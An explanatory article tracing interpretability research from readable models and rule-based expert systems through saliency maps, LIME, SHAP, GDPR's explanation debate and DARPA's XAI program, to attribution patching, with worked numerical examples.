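# From explainable AI to mechanistic interpretability

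## Readable models and neural networks

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than one that a person wrote step by step. The most capable models today are neural networks, which are formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can print all of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the network classified one chest X-ray as normal and another as diseased.

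Researchers have tried to close that gap in several ways, and they disagree about what counts as understanding a network and what the understanding is for. Explainable AI (XAI), a movement strongest from about 2016 to 2021, aimed to give users reasons for a model's decisions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by the computations its internal parts carry out, and the term also refers to the community that grew up around that aim. An older view, from statistics and rule-based AI, is that when a decision matters, people should use a model they can read in the first place.

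### Models that fit on a page

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a readable model in full. An algorithm fitted it to court records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

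An additive score is a total of points. Rudin reproduces one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds one point each for two or more prior arrests, a longer arrest record, an arrest under a local ordinance, and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and it subtracts one for release at 40 or later. A person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which a table converts into a 73.1% risk. A decision tree is a third readable form, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction.

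In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace readable models back more than 200 years to regression, and rule-based learning to the 1960s. A readable model can still be a bad one. A parole score from 1928, which Rudin also cites, added risk points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". But because the score was readable, anyone could see the prejudice and object to it.

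### What a neural network computes

For the same 22-year-old, a network could receive two inputs. The first is the number of prior arrests, which is 2, and the second is 1 because the person is under 25 (it would otherwise be 0). A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. In the simplest common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation.

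Let neuron A have weights 0.5 for arrests and 1 for youth, and the constant −1. Its activation is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 1. Neuron B has weights −1 and 1 and no constant, so its sum is −2 + 1 = −1 and its activation is 0. A and B form a layer. An output neuron then weights A by 0.6 and B by 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, on a scale where 1 means a new arrest.

Training sets the weights. Suppose the police did arrest this person again, so the right answer was 1. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the error changes as that weight rises. The slope for the output neuron's weight on A is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.8, so raising that weight reduces the error. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, this weight rises from 0.6 to 0.68, and if no other weight changed, the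 error would fall to about 0.10. The chain rule of calculus gives the slopes for the previous layer in the same way, so A's weight on arrests has slope −0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = −0.96. The output neuron's weight on B has slope zero because B was inactive, so it doesn't change. The computer repeats this over many examples.

Nobody specified what neuron A should represent. A reader can work it out in a network this small, but the method does not scale to millions of neurons. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the structure that training produces. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and the learned weights then determine what the parts do together. That is why people call networks black boxes even though, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out, every parameter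 and operation is known. Rudin also uses "black box" for models that companies keep secret, which may be quite simple.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, take in a grid of pixel brightnesses. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the filter's weights and adds the results. A horizontal filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 on three equally bright pixels and 1 where they go from dark (0) to bright (1), so it picks out vertical edges. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and can respond to textures or parts of objects.

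Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in large models. Each layer adds its results to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Neurons work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. After "the keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the last position, where the model needs it to give "are" a higher probability than "is". The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

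### Rule traces and rule extraction

MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on drugs for blood infections and meningitis, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule, for instance, inferred a bacterium's probable identity from its stain, shape and need for oxygen. MYCIN reached conclusions by chaining rules together, and it recorded the chain. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules that led there, or ask why it was requesting a piece of information and see the rule that would use it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified the work by arguing that experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. Almost all commercial tools for building expert systems adopted the same kind of trace.

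These traces were faithful because they listed the rules that had run, but William Clancey, one of the builders, found that they were of surprisingly little use to students. For example, one rule held that a child under eight should not get tetracycline. The trace could cite that rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that such rules are compressed forms of underlying disease models and can be justified only by appealing to this deeper knowledge. In 1993, Clancey recalled labeling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and thought a more accurate label was "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

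Neural networks had no rules to list, so from the late 1980s some researchers tried to extract rules from them. One method was to search for the combinations of inputs that push a neuron's sum above zero. Neuron A, for example, is active for people under 25 with at least one prior arrest and for older people with at least three. But twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow about a million combinations, and neurons in later layers take in graded activations instead of yes-or-no facts. Another method used only the network's inputs and outputs. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, gave a trained network invented cases and grew a decision tree to match its answers. Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agreed. Much of explainable AI later reused this approach of fitting a readable model to imitate an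 unreadable one.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman thought his colleagues were giving up too much accuracy for readability. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures. Statisticians in the first, who made up 98% of the profession by Breiman's estimate, assume a formula, often linear, for how nature produced the data, fit it, and draw conclusions from the fitted coefficients. Those in the second treat nature's mechanism as unknown and judge a model only by its accuracy on new cases.

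Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown Colorado judges a large tree of the causes of court delay, and heard one say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests, which take a vote among perhaps a hundred trees grown with some randomness, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition task, the error rate was 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for the forest. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why."

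Breiman gave an example using data on 19 variables for 155 hepatitis patients, where the task was to predict who survived. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable one weight, was wrong in 17.4% of cases, and its coefficients singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest was wrong in 12.3%. To find out what the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients the trees had not seen and measured how much the errors rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. They were highly correlated, so each could replace the other, and either one alone was enough for an error rate of 14.3%. Logistic regression was the more readable model, but it had singled out the wrong variables.

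Breiman also warned that many models can be about equally accurate but differ in which variables are important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations can have nearly the same error.

Brad Efron and David Cox disagreed with Breiman in the discussion printed with his paper. Efron replied that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the effect of a new policy, and that these predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. A hospital project had already run into this problem.

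### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

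A less accurate method in the same project learned if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors concluded the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

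A model with this pattern would do well on any test set from the same hospitals, because the test patients had received the same care. If hospitals used it to decide whom to admit, they could send asthmatics home without the treatment that had made earlier asthmatic patients look safe.

Nobody inspected the neural networks to see whether they had learned the pattern. The team inferred that they had, because a cruder method had found it in the same data. The team could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but it rejected the networks because they might have similar faults that no one had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care, and the networks had learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team used logistic regression instead, where correcting for asthma meant changing a single weight.

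Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. In a generalized additive model each input has its own curve, and the prediction is a sum of the curves' heights:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs, such as age with cancer

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the risk to at least about 23%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. On 4,352 test patients, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the readable model recovered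 most of that fairly small difference.

The asthma term again wrongly lowered the predicted risk, but now an expert could delete it or redraw its graph. Other graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. An odd curve for heart rate led the researchers to notice that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, the code for a normal or unmeasured rate.

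Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when doctors use it to decide what the care should be. The graph alone therefore did not reveal an error; recognizing one required knowledge of the medicine and the intended use. Larger models are also harder to read. The model for a second task, predicting hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients.

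### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general argument about explaining black boxes in high-stakes uses such as medicine, bail and parole. The explanation is usually a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, for example, misdescribes it the other 10%.

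A simple model fitted to imitate another model can closely match its outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race affected the linear model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race could affect the linear model's predictions even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin argues that ProPublica's method could not show that COMPAS depends on race, but does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it. Saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image mattered to an output, draw a related criticism because they do not show how the network uses those parts.

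The other half of the argument is that a black box is often unnecessary. On the Broward County data, the three-rule list has about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead entered an additive model that was as accurate as the black boxes, and they won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them helped much more.

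Why should this hold elsewhere? Here Rudin borrows the Rashomon effect and turns it around. Where Breiman saw a reason to distrust the picture any single model gives, Rudin sees room for choice: if a dataset allows a large set of accurate models, the set probably contains a simple one. That is a conjecture about data, and Rudin presents it as one. Finding the simple model can also be hard. The algorithm behind the three-rule list minimizes

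(fraction of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so the algorithm uses theorems to eliminate most candidates in advance. On the Florida data, it found the best list in under a minute. Rudin therefore proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring their sellers to report how well readable models perform.

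The main reply to Rudin is that her argument is weaker for images and language. Her best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. A single pixel means nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. For images, Rudin proposes a network with an extra layer that stores prototypes, which are pieces of training pictures. To classify a bird, it compares the head in the photograph with a stored head of a clay-colored sparrow, does the same for the throat and feathers, and adds up the similarities. The network does classify the bird by these comparisons, and its accuracy stays close to that of the ordinary network it came from. But the layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to read as before. For language, every system that can write a competent essay or a working program is a large neural network, and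 no readable model comes close. Rudin's argument, though strong for a parole score, doesn't help someone who needs to understand a language model.

### A word without an agreed meaning

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had raised a broader doubt about giving up predictive power, that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care. Lipton's main complaint, though, was that papers called their models "interpretable" without defining the word and seemed to mean different things by it.

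Some researchers who called a model interpretable meant that a person could go through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which Lipton called simulatability. Some meant that each input and weight has an intuitive reading (decomposability), and some that the training procedure is well understood, for example that it provably arrives at a unique solution (algorithmic transparency). Others meant that the model's outputs could be explained afterwards, without necessarily describing the mechanism. A linear model does well on algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs, and Lipton observed that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. Even single weights can be misleading, since the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also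 has inputs for old age and infancy. Lipton recommended that anyone who calls a model interpretable fix a definition and show that the model meets it.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) addressed the lack of a test for interpretability. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application or declared a class of models interpretable and optimized within it. Both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it." Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. The pneumonia project fits that description because its models predicted deaths under existing care, while the hospital wanted to know which patients it could safely send home. Sorting mail by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or people have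 used the system long enough to trust it.

They proposed three levels of testing. The most demanding level evaluates an explanation in real use, for example by checking whether doctors who see it make better diagnoses and whether it helps as much as a colleague's explanation would. A less demanding test gives laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding involves no people and measures a proxy for clarity, such as the number of rules. It is sound only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding. By this standard, although the three-rule list is short, it still needs evidence that judges make better decisions with it.

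Neither paper settled the matter, and in 2020 Molnar and colleagues still listed the lack of an accepted rigorous definition among the field's open problems. In a survey also called *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and coauthors complained that review papers kept confusing explaining a black box with designing a readable model. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mostly set definitions aside and focused on research practice. In May 2026, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues were still asking for reproducible, falsifiable claims about models.

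## Saliency maps and DARPA's explainable AI program

Between 2013 and 2017, several research groups found ways to explain a neural network's decisions one at a time, without replacing the network or understanding it as a whole. The explanations were meant for the person who had to act on the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The prediction comes with a short list showing that sneezing and headache counted in favor of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge and decide whether to accept the prediction, without knowing what any neuron does.

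Attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map.

### Gradients, from pixels to regions

Training uses gradients to measure how the error changes with each weight. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept the weights fixed and computed how fast the score for a class, such as "dog", changes with each pixel. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a nonlinear deep network, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, and computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

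The two-neuron network from the previous section gave 0.6 for a 22-year-old with two prior arrests. The slope of that output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for arrests and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for being under 25, so the plain gradient ranks being under 25 above arrests.

For photographs, the bright areas of the map tended to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used these areas to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, although they had not trained their network on boxes. The winning team trained its network on boxes and had an error rate of 29.9%.

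A gradient, however, describes only the effect of a very small change in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the problem with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it produced the whole output. Similarly, when an image network gives "dog" a probability close to 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for the pixels that produced that result.

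Plain gradient maps also differ little between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looks nearly the same as the map for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, got around this by working with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a coarse grid of activations Aᵏ, for example 14 by 14, which shows where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM computes

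αₖ = average over the grid of ∂(class score)/∂Aᵏ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ estimates how much filter k supports the class. Adding up the weighted grids and then dropping negative values leaves the regions that support "cat" and removes most of the dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used the method to repair a model. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test was 90%. The maps were useful here because a person could recognize a face and knew that the answer should not depend on it.

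Grad-CAM did less well at describing the network. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was low, but higher than for the older methods they tested.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat spots by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and ends at the real input x. For a network F, the attribution to input i is

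IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to its normal appearance. The integral is the average slope for pixel i along the way, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changed. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

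For the arrest network, the baseline can be a person aged 25 or older with no arrests, for whom the output is 0. Neuron A becomes active halfway along the path, so the average slope is 0.15 for arrests (half of 0.3) and 0.3 for youth (half of 0.6). Multiplying these slopes by the distances, 2 for arrests and 1 for youth, gives an attribution of 0.3 each. The attributions add up to 0.6, as they should, and youth no longer ranks first.

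A common test of an attribution method deletes the pixels it scores highest and measures how far the network's score drops. But the score may drop only because the network never saw images with holes in training. Sundararajan and colleagues found no test that could separate a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the network, so they listed mathematical properties that any method should have. One of them, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. The attributions therefore cannot reflect how a network computes its answer, which is what some people wanted to know.

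The user still has to choose the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero because it matches the baseline, even if the black feathers identify the bird.

### LIME, the husky and the wolf

Gradients require access to the inside of the network. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "wolf", it

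1. divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels;
2. makes many copies with a random selection of patches grayed out;
3. records the classifier's probability of "wolf" for each copy;
4. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original;
5. fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are present, using only a few patches.

The explanation consists of the patches with the largest positive weights. This is the old idea of fitting a readable model to an unreadable one, except that the readable model has to match the other only near one input. It can fail even there. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

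Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image had snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three trusted it afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

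The experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a fault that the experimenters already knew about, though people often retell it as if the fault had surprised the network's makers. The explanations did help. But nearly half of the students had suspected that the classifier relied on snow without seeing any explanation, and none of them was shown a good classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones.

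Another experiment did compare two versions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The original was 94% accurate, partly because it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. A version trained without many of these clues was only 88.6% accurate on the same test, but on religious and atheist websites it was right 69.0% of the time, against 57.3% for the original. Test accuracy alone would have favored the original, but crowd workers who saw the explanations side by side usually picked the version that did better on the websites.

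### A Shapley value by hand

The weights and distances in LIME were rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled way to choose them and found one in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over all possible orders.

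Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 0 without symptoms, 5 with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 with both. When a patient has both symptoms and fever is counted first, fever raises the score by 5 and cough then lowers it by 3. If cough is counted first, the effects are swapped. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom contributes (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and together they account for the score of 2.

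For M inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a sum of contributions. They also showed that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's assigned contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Finally, they found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

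The exact calculation is slow because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so programs use samples or shortcuts. A model that requires an age also cannot run without one, so when S leaves out age, f(S) has to be an average over possible ages. The usual shortcut draws the missing values independently of the others. This can produce an 18-year-old with a 20-year arrest record, so the explanation depends partly on the model's output for people who cannot exist.

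The arrest network shows how much the choice of method can matter. With the same baseline as before, its output is 0 for arrests alone, 0.4 for youth alone (because neuron B becomes active) and 0.6 for both. Arrests add 0 when included first and 0.2 when included second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.1. Youth adds 0.4 when included first and 0.6 when included second, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

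| Input | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prior arrests | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Under 25 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both account for the full 0.6, and each has a uniqueness proof. They disagree because the Shapley calculation includes a young person with no arrests, for whom neuron B is active, while the straight path used by integrated gradients never activates B. Sundararajan and colleagues knew of such cases and called the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. The choice matters to a defendant who wants to know whether age or record counted more.

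Lundberg and Lee argued that SHAP fits human intuition better. They asked people to divide the credit in simple stories, including the one about fever and cough, and the most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME. But the participants already understood the models in those stories, while a user of explainable AI doesn't understand the model being explained.

### Did Europe create a right to explanation?

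The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, gave people a further reason to want such methods. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as refusing credit, and it entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation, also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

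Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the law would in effect create a right to explanation, and researchers soon cited this as a reason for their work. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They argued that the binding articles required only a general description of how the system works, and that legislators had deliberately left the stronger wording in the recital. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information about the system's logic is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person understand and contest the decision.

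The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be sufficient, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough.

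Wachter and two colleagues had proposed nearly the same thing in 2017 under the name of counterfactual explanation. A rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that such answers resemble the explanations people give each other, but that in deep networks the same search also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that flip the network's answer. Unlike a required income, which an applicant can use, a pattern of invisible noise that changes an image's label from "cat" to "toaster" tells a user almost nothing.

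### How people explain things to each other

The resemblance to everyday explanation mattered because most researchers had relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and are biased in which ones they choose. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They explain things in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes.

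A saliency map does not fit this description well. It has no stated alternative, so it cannot show why the network answered "wolf" rather than "husky". It is also the same for an expert and a beginner. *Explainable AI* (2017), a related paper by Miller and colleagues, presented contrast as an opportunity, because a question that names an alternative is often easier to answer. The explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause of the event. The paper's subtitle warned of "inmates running the asylum", meaning that experts in building models were poor judges of what would help a layperson.

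### DARPA's program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, made the largest attempt to bring the methods and the psychology together. DARPA formulated its explainable AI program in 2015, and Gunning presented it to prospective applicants in August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

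In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the program was meant for end users who depend on an AI system's decisions. Examples included an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, knowing that many are false alarms, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. These users should be able to tell why the system did something, when it would fail and when to trust it. DARPA also assumed that the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain, and wanted to improve explanations without losing much accuracy.

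Eleven teams each built an explainable model and an interface for presenting the explanations. Some changed the network itself or trained a second network to write explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) gives the example of a system that labels a bird a downy woodpecker and explains that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. An explanation like this can be true of the bird without being the reason for the network's answer. Other teams built more readable models, or treated the model as a black box and experimented on it, as LIME does. Rutgers University chose training examples that would best teach a user how the model decides. Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the Grad-CAM paper, worked on a team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN, which used Grad-CAM to help explain a system's answers to questions about images.

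A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It distinguished five questions that a single rating would combine: whether an explanation is good by expert criteria, whether users like it, whether they can predict what the system will do, whether they do their own task better, and whether they trust the system when they should and not otherwise.

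The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation, which compared people using the new system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none. A control group used the best available ordinary system. This control was important because an explainable model might be less accurate than an ordinary one, and good explanations would then only make up for the lost accuracy. In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem, from strategy games to video search, which made the results hard to compare.

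### What the user studies found

Matt Turek, who managed the program in its last years, summed up the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. The studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 worked under a researcher's supervision and 10,800 worked alone, for example on crowdsourcing sites. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, though the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Turek did not give effect sizes, so these findings are better evidence of when explanations help than of how much they help.

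A study of radiologists shows why the psychologists had kept their measures separate. Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare explained a model's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar cases from its training data. The radiologists then predicted the model's answer better than they predicted the patient's actual condition. They had learned how the model behaved, which is useful for deciding when to rely on it but is different from diagnosing patients better.

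Several of the clearest successes helped developers instead of end users. A team at the University of California, Berkeley compared the image regions behind a network's decision with those behind similar decisions in training, and used mismatches to correct the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, but they are evidence against the assumption that explanation must reduce accuracy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker had secretly trained to fail when a trigger appears in the image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection alone.

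The program did not produce a general-purpose explanation for users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by one of the participating teams, concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. It also reported that many high-scoring game-playing agents were too brittle to explain because they had no sensible strategy to describe. At Oregon State University, participants who used explanations with an adapted version of the military's after-action review found more of an AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false alarms, than participants who had the explanations alone.

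### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

By the time the program ended, research was moving from classifiers to language models. Davies and Khakzar write that "interpretation" had mostly meant saliency methods but came to mean studying what a model has learned and which algorithms it runs. They compare the change to psychology's turn in the 1960s from behavior to mental processes. The older methods also suited language models less well, because a classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, while a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own attribution to everything before it. Even for classifiers, researchers had found that some saliency maps barely changed after they randomized a network's weights, and that a model's owner could manipulate LIME and SHAP to hide bias.

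SHAP is still a standard tool for models of tabular data such as credit records, and the theory of feature attribution continues to develop. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients. This strengthens the case for the method, but each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions that somebody has to choose. The paper offers a checklist for reporting these choices. Evidence from users is scarcer, and according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, researchers often do not test explainable AI on people at all.

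Researchers have also used gradients to study the inside of networks. Grad-CAM measured the influence of internal activations, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) later extended integrated gradients to internal neurons. To test whether an activation causes an output, mechanistic interpretability researchers replace it with its value from another input and run the model again, which is called activation patching. A large model has too many activations to test one by one, so in 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If an activation would fall from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6.

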